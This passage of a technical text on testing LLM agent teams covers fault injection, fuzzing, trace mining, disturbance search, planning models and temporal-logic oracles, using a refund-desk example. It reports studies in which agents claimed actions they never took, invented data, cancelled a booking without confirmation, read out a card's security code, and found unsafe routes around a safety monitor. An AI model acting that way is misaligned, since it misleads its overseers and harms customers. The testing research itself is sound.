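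Copying the recorded mix of faults exactly would be a poor way to find rare failures. If the tester drew 80 tests from MCP-Injector's mix, about 53 would involve a permanent error message and only one a delayed reply. A mix that matches real operation is useful for estimating how well the team copes with a typical fault. Tests meant to discover failures work better if they include every plausible fault at least once and use the records for details, such as how long a real delay lasts.

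### Counting the combinations

Suppose the tester chooses five faults that can occur at any step: silence, delay, duplication, malformed content and a plausible wrong answer. The refusal workflow has four steps and each payment workflow has six. With one fault per run, the number of tests is

5 × (4 + 6 + 6) = 80

Two faults at different steps give many more. Each pair of steps allows 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. There are 6 pairs of steps in the refusal workflow and 15 in each payment workflow, so the total is

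25 × (6 + 15 + 15) = 900

The 80 single-fault tests contain some repetition, because all three workflows begin with the same two steps and both payment workflows end with the same two. Injecting each fault only once for each action in a given planning state reduces the 16 steps to 10 and the 80 tests to 50. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a related method for ordinary software, in which a tool called Legolas used the system's state to decide where to inject faults and found 20 previously unknown bugs in six distributed systems. But 80 tests are few enough to keep, and the smaller set could miss some failures because a planning state doesn't include the conversation. For example, the payment agent might handle a duplicate approval correctly when the clearance came last but mishandle it when the clearance came first.

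The 900 pairs are harder to justify, especially since each test needs several runs. There are several ways to select from them:

| Selection | Tests | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of faults at different steps | 900 | Three or more faults in one run |
| Only steps that are directly linked | 425 | Faults that interact from a distance |
| A fault at every step, arranged to include every pair | 75 | Later faults may never fire |
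| Each pair of steps once, with the faults rotated | 36 | Most exact combinations |

Two steps are directly linked if one uses the other's result, or if a later step needs both. The refusal workflow has 3 such pairs, and each payment workflow has 7. Combining faults only in directly linked steps includes the pairing of a late approval with a duplicated clearance, since payment needs both. It excludes the pairing of a wrong price from records with a duplicated approval, although together these faults could send the wrong amount twice.

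The set of 75 uses an orthogonal array, a standard arrangement for testing combinations of settings. With five faults and six steps, 25 runs are enough to include every pair of faults at every pair of steps exactly once. This works well for settings such as browser and operating system, which all apply from the start. But in an agent team, a lost message at the first step may end the run before the other five faults occur. When a run fails, the tester also has to separate up to six possible causes.

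With 36 tests, the tester can try every pair of steps and use each of the 25 ordered pairs of fault types at least once. These tests will expose a failure that reliably occurs when faults of any two types are injected at a particular pair of steps. But if a failure requires one exact combination of faults and steps, the set has only a 4% chance of containing that combination.

It is often better to choose the second fault after seeing how the team recovers from the first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the principle behind lineage-driven fault injection, which Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein introduced for distributed data systems in 2015. The tester starts with a successful outcome, traces back to the messages that made it possible, and removes one. Suppose the tester drops the fraud clearance, the team requests another, and the refund succeeds. The new trace shows that the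 refund depended on the second clearance, so the next test drops both.

This pair is not among the 900 because both faults occur at the same step, but it can determine whether a run succeeds. Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence passed along a single-path workflow that could request fresh evidence. All 18 runs succeeded when they corrupted only the first delivery, and none did when they also corrupted the replacements. Working backward can also miss faults. It looks for messages whose absence would prevent success, so it can overlook a duplicate, which does harm by adding a message.

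Testers can also choose combinations of faults that share a cause. AgentChaos includes eight compound faults, such as a delay followed by an error when a service is overloaded. At the refund desk, a slow policy agent could plausibly cause both a late approval and a duplicate one, so it makes sense to test that pair before a pair of unrelated faults.

### Recognising an unfair test

A test is unfair if no agent could have succeeded with the information, tools and time available, for example if it delays an approval by ten minutes in a run that ends after five. Other cases are harder to spot because a test that is unfair to an agent can still reveal a weakness in the system around it.

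In one of Iannillo's tests, the agent had to work out how many years ago gravity was discovered, but the tool that supplied the date never replied. All three models ran out of time because the agent was stuck waiting for the tool. The result therefore reveals a missing time limit in the surrounding software and little about the models' judgement. The passes also needed checking, because in every run that succeeded despite an unresponsive tool, the agent had never called that tool.

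For a delivery fault, the planner can help determine whether success is possible. If the fraud check will never answer, the tester removes the "clear" action from the planning model and asks the planner for a plan that ends in payment. No such plan exists. The planner can still find one that ends in refusal, but that would be wrong for a customer whose order qualifies. The test should accept a different result, such as holding the case and telling the customer about the delay. If no agent at the desk can do that, the tester has found a gap in the design and shouldn't blame the payment agent.

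A content fault can show which team checks better only if some agent could have found evidence against the false message. If the records agent reports $45 for the $40 lamp, the payment agent can catch the mistake only if it can look up the order or has seen the right price elsewhere. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every path that carried the evidence, all 72 runs failed, with or without their defences. Such a test shows only the limit of what checking can achieve.

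Instructions can also make a test unfair. In the "blind trust" fault from *MAS-FIRE*, Jia and colleagues told a judging agent to accept another agent's work unconditionally, then put errors into that work. On tasks it had solved without the fault, the team succeeded 71% of the time with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with the generally stronger GPT-5, which followed the bad instruction more faithfully. *MAS-FIRE* concludes that agents need some scepticism about their instructions. The result is a useful warning against such prompts, but it is an unfair comparison of models because a model can score higher by disobeying its instructions.

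If a tester is unsure whether a test is fair, they can first replace the payment agent with a short script that receives the same messages and has the same tools. The test is fair if the script can reach an accepted result without knowing about the fault in advance. If a clearance is missing, the script might wait, ask once more and then hold the case. If a forged clearance is identical to a real one, the script would have to pay, and the agent should pay too.

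## Finding cases that the planning model leaves out

A planner can only combine the actions and effects in its model, so a tester could inject every fault at every step of the planner's workflows and still miss a case that nobody described. In the refund desk's model, for example, no action makes "approved" false again. Suppose the policy agent approves a refund for a cracked lamp, and the customer then writes, "Actually, I dropped it while unpacking it." The company doesn't refund damage that customers cause, so the policy agent sends the payment agent a note withdrawing its approval. None of the planner's workflows contains that note, so no test will lose it, delay it or check whether the payment agent obeys it.

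To find cases that the planning model leaves out, the tester can start from the agents' prompts or past runs, search through possible disturbances, or ask a language model where the team is likely to fail.

### Fuzzing from the agents' own prompts

Fuzzing runs software many times with random changes and builds on the changes that lead to new behaviour. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to agent teams built with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework. One tested team, ShortsMaker, uses a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director to produce short videos. The director has to make the video and then speak again to end the run. But the team's settings don't allow any agent to speak twice in a row, so the run gets stuck in a loop.

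FLARE first uses a language-model agent to write a specification for the team. This agent reads the team's source code, including the prompts, tools and rules for who speaks next, along with notes on how AutoGen works. The specification describes what each agent should do, how it should use its tools, which agents depend on others and how a run should end.

Another language-model agent lists the behaviour that the tests should cover. For each agent in the team, it lists the separate tasks in that agent's prompt and three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing valid for three turns in a row, continuing after the run should have ended, and doing things outside its job. It also lists every valid order in which the agents can act. ShortsMaker has one valid order if the developer fixes the sequence, and two if the voice actor and graphic designer can go in either order.

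The fuzzing then starts from a set of tasks, most of them written by a language model. For each new test, FLARE picks an earlier one and may change one agent's temperature, model family, or both. If the team has no fixed speaking order, FLARE may also shuffle the order in which the agents start. When a run covers something new, FLARE becomes more likely to reuse that test and that kind of change. The paper's introduction also mentions changing the user's input, but in its method section the task stays fixed because a different task could have a different correct result.

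To judge a run, one language-model agent compares a condensed log with the specification, and a second reviews the violations that the first reports. They discuss each case until they agree or reach a limit. The log contains the order of speakers, the tool calls, and excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each agent's messages. Both agents could therefore miss a withdrawal note that appears elsewhere in a long message.

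Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 open-source applications, each 80 to 550 lines long. They compared it with two conventional fuzzers for Python programs and a fuzzer that rewrites users' requests.

| Result | FLARE | Best of the three baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Valid orders of agents covered | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| Behaviour within agents covered | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Crashes found | 5 | 6 |
| Other failures found | 56 | Not checked |

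Of the 56 other failures, 25 involved an agent's task, 16 its use of tools, 11 the end of the run and 4 the order of agents. In one case, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome analysed Milan instead.

The baselines could detect only crashes and may have caused similar failures that went undetected, so the last row doesn't show that FLARE's changes provoke more failures. Applying FLARE's judges to the baselines' runs would be a more useful comparison. People checked the specifications and found 61 of the 64 parts correct, but Hui and colleagues describe no similar check of the failures. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, the number of reported failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. They credit the newer model's better comprehension, though some of the extra reports could be false alarms.

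Switching an agent's model also creates a different system, as Dobslaw and colleagues argued. If a run fails after the switch, the tester should repeat it with the original model before reporting a bug in the current team. A failure that occurs only with the new model is still a useful warning about a future upgrade.

For the refund desk, the list of behaviours may be more useful than the fuzzing. If the policy agent's prompt says "tell payment if an approval no longer holds", the list should include withdrawn approvals, and the tester can add them to the planning model before running anything. The specification is less trustworthy because it can leave out the same rules as the system under test, as can a planning model copied from the orchestrator's code.

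### Mining past conversations and traces

A tester without access to an agent's prompts can learn how it behaves by talking to it. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that does this using only the chat window. AgentEval looks for workflow boundaries, the points where an agent must check something before going on, for example by asking a customer to confirm a cancellation.

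AgentEval first holds 12 conversations of up to six turns each. In the first four, it asks what the agent can do, completes two ordinary requests and repeats one to see whether the answer is consistent. It uses the other eight to explore whatever the earlier ones covered least. A language model then labels each reply by its purpose, so "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number" get the same label. Finally, a program draws an arrow from each label to every label that directly followed it. For an airline's booking agent, the graph had 46 labels and 54 arrows.

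For each activity, the tool has a language model write tests that disturb it. A test repeats the steps that lead to the activity, then does something awkward, such as confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked for confirmation. Another language model reads only the conversation and marks the test as passed, failed or inconclusive.

Lin and colleagues tried this on four customer service agents from a benchmark called τ³-bench, for an airline, a shop, a telecom company and a bank. They repeated the whole process five times, writing up to 50 boundary tests per agent each time. To check the results, they used a separate language model with access to the agents' code, policies and databases, then inspected the failures it accepted by hand. They also compared AgentEval with three simpler ways of choosing what to disturb:

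| How the test writer chose | Different boundaries per agent, on average | Confirmed failures in up to 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, from the conversations | 37 | 32 |
| A random turn in a conversation | 32 | 39 |
| Freely, with a summary of the graph | 38 | 21 |
| Each activity in the graph in turn | 42 | 43 |

Using the graph to choose tests spread them over more boundaries, but it found only four more failures than choosing turns at random. The agents had few faults to find and the results varied between repetitions, so this is weak evidence that the graph finds more failures. The graph is still a good way to avoid writing the same test twice.

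The failures were serious. In one test, a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking and withdrew the request in the next message, but the airline agent had already cancelled the booking without asking for confirmation. The bank's agent read out a debit card's stored security code to a customer who had just given the wrong one. Someone still has to check the reports, because people confirmed only 43 of the 81 boundary-test failures that the language model with access to the code had accepted.

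Lin and colleagues also planted faults in the agents. The tests caught an average of 28 of the 32 faults in prompts but only 17 of the 29 in tools. When a tool returned a wrong value, the shop's agent often worked out the right one from context. Other tool faults, such as a refund tool paying the wrong amount, leave no sign in the conversation.

AgentEval tests a single conversational agent from outside. At the refund desk, it could play the customer and reveal what happens when the customer changes their story, but it would have no access to the policy agent's note to the payment agent. To mine the whole team's behavior, the tester needs the internal traces.

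In a small example, *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) recovered a graph from the traces of an orchestrator with two checking agents. In the graph, the orchestrator calls one of the checkers and then makes the final decision. The paper also grouped 98 final answers by meaning. Two groups contained 95 of them, and the other three answers each formed a group of its own. The analysis treated those three as negligible, which made sense for finding typical behaviour, but a tester looking for rare failures should read them first. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a method that builds compact graphs of this kind in milliseconds and uses them to predict failures.

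A mined graph can contain routes that no run has taken. Suppose one refund trace has a refusal followed by a fraud clearance, and another has a clearance followed by a payment. The graph combines them into a route from refusal to clearance to payment. The tester shouldn't copy that route into the planning model as permitted behaviour, but it is a good test of whether a clearance after a refusal can mislead the payment agent.

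### Searching for the smallest disturbance

Another approach is to start from the rules that the team must never break and search for a disturbance that breaks one. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, express this as an optimisation problem. They call each rule a contract, meaning a condition that a program can check in a trace. The search looks for the disturbance *δ* with the lowest cost among those that break at least one contract:

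minimise cost(*δ*), subject to Fail(*δ*) = 1 and cost(*δ*) ≤ *B*

Here *B* is the budget, which keeps disturbances small enough to be plausible. It doesn't limit the number of runs, so the tester needs a separate limit for that. The cost of a disturbance is the sum of its costs at each step:

cost at one step = *a* × tokens changed + *b* × faults activated + *c* × size of the change to a reply

The tester chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose the refund desk's tester charges 0.1 for each token, 2 for each fault and 1 for each altered field in a reply, with a budget of 5. The rules forbid paying the wrong amount and refunding damage that the case record attributes to the customer. A search might produce these results:

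| Disturbance | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change eight tokens in the customer's first message | 0.8 | Correct payment |
| After the approval, add "Actually, I dropped it while unpacking it" (about ten tokens) | 1.0 | Policy withdraws the approval, but payment sends the money |
| Delay the fraud clearance | 2.0 | Correct payment |
| Change the lamp's price in the records agent's reply | 3.0 | Payment of $45 for a $40 lamp |

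The search would report the extra message as the smallest disturbance that broke a rule. Nobody would have to think of a withdrawn approval beforehand, because a rule about damage would be enough to expose the failure. FLARE wouldn't make this change because it alters the correct result of the task, but a rule that applies to every refund still works after such a change.

The search can choose disturbances at random, improve on sequences that came close to a violation, or use a program trained to choose each disturbance based on the last result. Paduraru and colleagues suggest applying disturbances to prompts, outside services, retrieved documents and shared memory. When the search finds a violation, it stores the disturbance, the broken rule, the step where it broke, and anything else needed to repeat the run, so that the tester can rerun the case after every change to the team. If the collection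 of stored cases grows too large, a smaller set that still includes every serious violation may be enough.

Paduraru and colleagues report no full experiment, so it isn't yet known how many failures such a search would find or how many runs it would need. The formula also leaves the tester to judge how likely a change is in real use, because its cost term measures only how much the search changed. A forged approval might have the same cost as a late one, although late approvals are probably far more common.

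The other problem is that a disturbance that breaks a rule once may do nothing on the next run, so the smallest one in the results may have broken the rule by chance. When the search program learns as it goes, Paduraru and colleagues penalize it for choosing disturbances whose results vary between replays. This makes bugs easier to reproduce, but it also steers the search away from a failure that happens in one run out of twenty. A tester who cares about rare failures should keep the penalty small and repeat promising cases.

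### Asking a language model for likely weaknesses

A language model can also use its general knowledge to suggest how the team might fail, before the team has run. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's code, asks the developer questions one at a time, and searches for papers and bug reports about similar systems. It then lists likely weaknesses for the developer to confirm or correct.

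For each weakness, the program plays a customer in three conversations and scores the agent from 1 to 10. The first conversation has a difficulty of 5.5 out of 10. If the agent scores *s*, the difficulty of the next one is

5.5 + 3 × (2/(1 + *e*^(−(*s* − 5.5)/2)) − 1)

A score of 8 raises the difficulty to about 7.2, and a score of 3 lowers it to about 3.8. The third conversation uses a weighted average of the adjustments from both earlier results, with more weight on scores near the middle. This moves the tests towards the point where the agent begins to struggle. It is less suited to finding occasional failures on easy requests, because three conversations give them little chance to appear. Komoravolu and Mrini acknowledge that their program may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

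The program was compared with ten professional annotators on a travel planner and an agent that writes Wikipedia articles. The program took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' work took ten days, including scheduling. On the travel planner, the annotators reported five kinds of problem. The program covered three of them but missed problems with tone and formatting. It also tested five kinds that no annotator had mentioned.

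Komoravolu and Mrini overstate the travel planner results when they conclude that the program found more diverse and severe failures than the annotators did. The agent scored between 8.2 and 8.9 on four of the five extra kinds of problem, so it mostly handled what the program had proposed as weaknesses. The Wikipedia results support the conclusion better, since the agent scored only 3.5 on handling contradictory requirements, a problem that no annotator had reported.

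The program's proposals depend on what it reads. Without the code and the web search, it listed six kinds of weakness for the travel planner instead of eight, and seven for the Wikipedia agent instead of ten. But this version also suggested that the travel planner might invent prices and availability, which the full version had left out. Asking for several lists is worthwhile, since each one costs little to generate. The experiment mostly used GPT-4.1 mini, and current models may well produce better suggestions.

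The program tests single agents, so testing the refund desk requires a different question. A tester could give a language model the table of eight actions and the agents' prompts, then ask what an agent might do that the table doesn't allow. Plausible answers include "Policy reverses its decision after approving" and "two customers have the same name". Each suggestion is a guess until the tester runs it and sees how the team responds.

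### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A planning model | Actions and effects outside the model |
| Fuzzing, as in FLARE | Source code, prompts and many runs | Rules missing from the prompts; failures that depend on a change in the request |
| Mining, as in AgentEval | Conversations or internal traces | Behaviour far from anything in the recorded runs |
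| Search within a budget | Rules that a program can check; a set of possible disturbances | Failures that break no stated rule |
| Language-model proposals | A description of the team, preferably with its code | Failures peculiar to this team; rare failures on easy requests |

These papers don't compare the methods on the same agent team, so the table is based more on how each method works than on measured performance. Language-model proposals are a sensible starting point because they take little effort and need no past runs. Once the desk has traces, the tester can mine them for messages that match no action in the planning model. The budgeted search can't start until someone has written the rules, but it can find a failure that nobody would have proposed. The planner remains the best source of complete routes to a goal, including the steps needed to reach a newly discovered case.

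### Adding a withdrawn approval to the model

When a trace contains an unfamiliar action, the tester first has to ask whether the company allows it. If a policy agent may never withdraw an approval, the note is a fault that a mock agent can inject, and the planning model should stay as it is. Suppose the company does allow withdrawals until the money has gone out. The tester then adds a ninth action:

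```
(:action withdraw-approval
  :parameters (?c - case)
  :precondition (and (approved ?c) (unpaid ?c))
  :effect (and (undecided ?c) (withdrawn ?c)
               (not (approved ?c))))
```

The action makes "approved" false and "undecided" true, so the policy agent can decide again. A replay of the original trace now correctly stops at `pay` because the refund is no longer approved. Under the old model, a replay that skipped the unfamiliar note would still treat the refund as approved and accept the payment.

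The new fact "withdrawn" lets the planner distinguish a case that has lost its approval from one that never had one, and it raises the number of states to 22. Without it, a withdrawal would return the case to a state that the search had already reached, either "order found" or "cleared". The search would still have 12 states, and no shortest plan would include a withdrawal.

The tester can now ask for a workflow that ends with the refund refused, the customer told and "withdrawn" true:

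```
open-case, find-order, approve, withdraw-approval, refuse, notify-refused
```

This workflow has six steps, so the five faults chosen earlier give another 30 single-fault tests. In one of them, the withdrawal never reaches the payment agent.

The model also needs new checks. Two short plans can test the new preconditions, one by trying to withdraw an approval before it has been given and the other by trying after the payment. The sequence `open-case`, `find-order`, `clear`, `approve`, `withdraw-approval`, `pay` should fail at its last step. If it doesn't, `withdraw-approval` does not remove the approval.

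Existing repair tools can't do all of this automatically. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues correct a planning model using plans known to work or fail. In Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's experiments, language models could add or remove preconditions and effects, but only for existing actions and using existing facts. In *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot look for the smallest set of repairs that makes an example plan work, which can include removing a condition. None of these repairs would create `withdraw-approval`, so a person has to write it or check a language model's draft.

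Such tools can also introduce errors into the planning model if a trace is mislabeled. If the tester labels the faulty original run as a plan that must work, the easiest repair may be to allow `pay` without an approval. The tester should therefore label a run as correct only after checking it against the refund policy. The original run belongs among the plans that must fail, with `pay` marked as the step where it fails.

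To test the payment agent under the new model, the tester must control the order of events, because the real agent may otherwise send the money before the withdrawal arrives. One mock can play the policy agent, sending the approval and then the withdrawal. Another can play the fraud check and wait to clear the customer until the payment agent has received both messages. The payment agent then has an approval, a withdrawal and a clearance in its context, and it should not pay.

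## Judging whether each agent acted correctly and at the right time

Suppose the policy agent approves the $40 refund for the lamp at 10:00, and the payment agent sends the money a few seconds later without waiting for the fraud check. The fraud check clears the customer at 10:02. The customer has received the right amount and a correct letter, and the desk's database matches that of a correct run. A test that checks only the result would pass, even though the payment agent would also have paid a fraudster.

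In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether a run was correct. It is harder for a team of agents than for most programs, because the team can take several valid routes to fulfil a request and word its responses in many acceptable ways.

### Right results from wrong runs

Agents often complete a task successfully but commit violations along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined agents on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline and retail customers and mainly scores the final state of a database. GPT-5 read the full transcripts and looked for six kinds of violation, including forbidden actions, invented data, and claims about actions the agent never took. Depending on the model and the type of customer, 27% to 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation.

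Counting only successes without violations changed the ranking of the models. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi K2 Thinking from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi K2 Thinking ahead. GPT-5 fell from 79% to 58%. Some of the violations, such as misquoting a policy or leaving a customer's question unanswered, are less serious than an unchecked payment.

### Four meanings of "the right time"

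An agent can get the timing wrong in ways other than paying too early. Suppose the company wants refunds sent within ten minutes of the last decision and treats a fraud clearance as valid for 24 hours.

| The agent should act... | Rule at the refund desk | A run that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| After its preconditions hold | A payment needs an approval and a clearance | The money goes out at 10:00 and the clearance arrives at 10:02 |
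| Before a deadline | The money goes out within ten minutes of the last decision | The payment agent keeps waiting for a message it already has |
| While its information is valid | The clearance is under 24 hours old, and the order hasn't changed since records read it | An earlier refund for the lamp completes while the case is open |
| Only when it is the one that should act | Only the payment agent sends money, and only for a case in its hands | Fraud check sends the money itself |

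A program can check all four if the trace records who acted, on which order and when.

### A first rule and its repair

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Two of its operators look backward. The expression once(*x*) is true if *x* has happened at some point so far. The expression (*x* since *y*) is true if *y* has happened and *x* has held at every step after it. With the first operator, "every payment is preceded by an approval and a clearance" becomes:

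```
always( pay → once(approve) and once(clear) )
```

The arrow means "only if": wherever pay occurs, the rest must be true. This rule catches the early payment. But an approval that the policy agent later withdrew still happened once, so the rule also accepts a payment made after the withdrawal. The repair is to require that no withdrawal has followed the approval:

```
always( pay → (not withdraw-approval since approve) and once(clear) )
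```

| Order of events | First rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| approve, clear, pay | Pass | Pass |
| clear, approve, pay | Pass | Pass |
| approve, pay, clear | Fail | Fail |
| approve, clear, withdraw-approval, pay | Pass | Fail |
| approve, withdraw-approval, approve, clear, pay | Pass | Pass |

The last row matters because a stricter repair, such as "no payment if any withdrawal has occurred", would reject the payment for a customer whom policy had approved again. Both rules must apply to each order separately, or one customer's clearance would permit another customer's payment. Both also accept two payments in a row, so the desk needs another rule that forbids a second payment for the same order.

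The other three meanings of "the right time" need clocks and names as well as order:

```
deadline:  always( ready → pay or withdraw-approval within 10 minutes )

validity:  always( pay → clear within the last 24 hours
                         and (not order-changed since find-order) )

turn:      always( pay → sender is the payment agent
                         and (not case-reassigned since handoff-to-payment) )
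```

Here "ready" is the moment when the payment agent has both decisions. A test can decide the validity and turn rules as soon as the payment happens. A run can't break the deadline rule until ten minutes have passed, so a test that stops after five minutes leaves that rule undecided.

Past-time logic can't express every requirement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that this logic can require an alarm to sound within a set number of steps, but can't limit the rate of false alarms over a rolling period. For the same reason, checking that "at most 2% of refunds go out late each week" requires a program that counts refunds.

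A team that does nothing also satisfies a rule about what must come first. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) therefore distinguishes "Before" rules, which apply only if the later call occurs, from "Seq" rules, which require the whole sequence to occur. The refund desk needs both, and its Seq rule requires every case to end in a payment and a letter, a refusal and a letter, or a hold that the customer knows about.

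A language model can draft such rules, but the tester should try each one on short traces like those in the table. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 translated written plans into a formal model and a temporal-logic goal, and a conventional checker then verified the model against the goal. The verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%, excluding the 6.9% of cases with no verdict. Some formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. GPT-5 scored higher, at 99.65%, when it judged the plans directly, so the translation added errors. The advantage of translating is that a person can read the rule and reuse it.

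### Allowing every valid order

The repaired rule allows approval and clearance to happen in either order. Constraints that order some pairs of events and leave others open form a partial order, and any trace that respects them should pass. If the desk had four independent checks before a payment, the same short rule would accept all 24 orders in which they could finish.

A fixed sequence is easier to write, but it rejects too many runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk with seven tools and a written refund procedure. In 50 runs with a planted mistake, the agent fetched the order again instead of reading the policy. A rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on correct scripted runs. But when a language model operated the desk, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the other checks had passed. Some of those 27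 may contain real mistakes, since the other checks don't cover everything, but a tester would have to read more than half of the apparently good runs to find out.

When agents work in parallel, one agent can issue a result before another acts, but the result can arrive too late for the second agent to use. Suppose the fraud check agent issues its clearance at 10:02:03, the payment agent sends the money at 10:02:10, and the clearance reaches the payment agent at 10:02:30. The clearance was issued before the payment, but the payment agent acted without it.

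The relevant order is the payment's causal past, which consists of the payment agent's own earlier steps, the messages it had received by then, and whatever led to those messages. *SoK* mentions logics designed for this purpose in distributed agent workflows. A tester can get most of the benefit by recording the sending and receiving of each message as separate events, then writing the rule in terms of the payment agent receiving the clearance.

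The distinction also shows whom to blame. Suppose an injected fault loses the withdrawal note and the payment agent sends the money. A rule about sent messages fails the run because the team made a wrong payment, while a rule about received messages passes the payment agent because it had no way to know about the withdrawal. Both verdicts are correct, so the tester should check both versions of the rule.

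### Contracts and the first broken rule

Paduraru and colleagues divide such rules into step contracts and trace contracts. A step contract, such as "only the payment agent may call the payment tool", applies to a single record in the trace. A trace contract, such as the rule about withdrawn approvals, applies to the run so far or the whole run. Each record contains the agent and its role, the action, the result, and links to the evidence behind any claim. The program adds a verdict that lists the broken contracts, their severity and any response, such as a retry.

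This gives the tester the first step at which a contract broke, which is a better place to start reading than the end of a long trace, though the cause may come earlier. For example, if the orchestrator wrongly told the payment agent that all checks were complete, the first broken contract is at the payment, but the mistake is in the orchestrator's message just before it.

One of their templates, "verify before acting", requires a verification step within the last *h* steps before any action with outside effects. At the refund desk, this is a poor substitute for the rules above. If *h* is 5, a valid run would fail if six messages about the customer's address came between the clearance and the payment, while a run would pass even if the approval had been withdrawn two steps before the payment. Counting minutes and checking for withdrawals avoids both errors.

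Another contract, specific to fault injection, requires the team to recognise an injected fault within a set number of steps and respond within a further set number, while the final result still satisfies every other contract. This distinguishes a team that handled a lost message from one that succeeded by luck. But the contract can also fail software that works correctly. If ordinary code discards a duplicate approval without logging it, the trace contains no evidence that the team recognised the fault. The tester should then either make the code log what it discards or accept the correct result as sufficient.

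Checking single steps is not enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a τ-bench study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey recommends reporting the share of tasks that a team completes correctly without breaking any rule during the run.

### Detecting a team that is getting nowhere

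Loops need a different kind of rule, because every step in a loop may be acceptable. Paduraru and colleagues propose measuring the work that remains:

Φ = unfinished subtasks + approvals awaited + active retries

The alarm condition is that the run has not ended and, for every step *t* from *k* to *k* + *w*,

Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) ≥ Φ(*s*ₜ)

This means the remaining work has failed to shrink *w* + 1 times in a row. The paper reports no trial of this measure, so it is worth trying on a slow but healthy refund, where the fraud check takes two minutes and the orchestrator asks for its status four times. Both decisions count as approvals, and there are no retries.

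| Step | Event | Unfinished subtasks | Approvals awaited | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The request arrives | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | Intake opens the case | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Records finds the order | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | The orchestrator asks policy and fraud check | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Policy approves | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5–8 | Fraud check answers "still checking" four times | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | Fraud check clears the customer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
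| 10 | Payment sends the money | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | Notice sends the letter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *w* = 3, a monitor watching the live run raises a false alarm at step 8. With *w* = 4 it raises none, but one more status query would trigger one. Applying the condition after the run avoids the false alarm, because the run did end. However, a team that repeats the same cycle forty times and then gives up also passes, because its run ended too.

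The measure can also miss a loop. Suppose the policy agent keeps returning the case to the records agent for one more detail. Each question adds a subtask and each answer removes one, so Φ alternates between two values and falls every second step. The alarm therefore never triggers if its window is two steps or longer.

A better rule is to track the lowest value of Φ so far and raise an alarm if no new low appears within a set number of steps. The endless questions never produce a new low. In the slow refund, Φ first reaches 4 at step 2 and doesn't go lower until step 9, so the limit must be at least seven steps.

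Counting steps fails when two agents are silently waiting for each other, because no steps occur, so the desk also needs a time limit. This limit should be based on the longest normal fraud check in past traces.

### Checking every action against a hidden planning model

Replaying a trace in the planning model checks each action's preconditions after the run. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea while agents were acting. Its 50 tasks covered five domains, including moving packages, assigning hospital beds and balancing load between servers. Each agent read a plain-English description of the rules, while a validator checked its actions against a PDDL model that the agent never saw.

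In the offline version, a language model wrote a whole plan at once. In the online version, an agent made one call at a time, either to inspect the current state or to change it. An action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the episode, because such an action might be dangerous in a real system. A malformed call only returned an error. Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the correct response was to report that.

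Across 1,800 episodes, the best offline combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks and the best online one only 40%. An online agent could have read the description, written a complete plan and then carried it out, so the environment didn't cause the drop. Only 7.3% of the online agents' actions followed a fresh check of the state. Broken preconditions ended 84% of the failed online episodes on solvable tasks. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, didn't help. The critic had only the same history and couldn't inspect the state, and its rejections used up the agent's limited number of calls.

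The systems recognised an impossible task in only 8.9% of the relevant episodes, and 13 of the 22 offline successes came from one task. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 episodes. These results are another reason to include requests that the refund desk can't fulfil.

The percentages are out of date. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none trained for long reasoning, and every agent worked alone. The diagnostic method still applies. The validator identified the first bad action and the precondition it broke, whereas a success rate would have shown only that agents failed. It also separated illegal steps from legal steps that did not lead to the goal.

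A hidden model judges actions against the true state of the world, which can be unfair to an agent when the tester has injected a fault. If a mock records agent reports the lamp as unpaid when an earlier refund has gone through, the validator correctly rejects the second payment, but this doesn't establish whether the payment agent should have noticed the error.

### Attaching a check to each subtask

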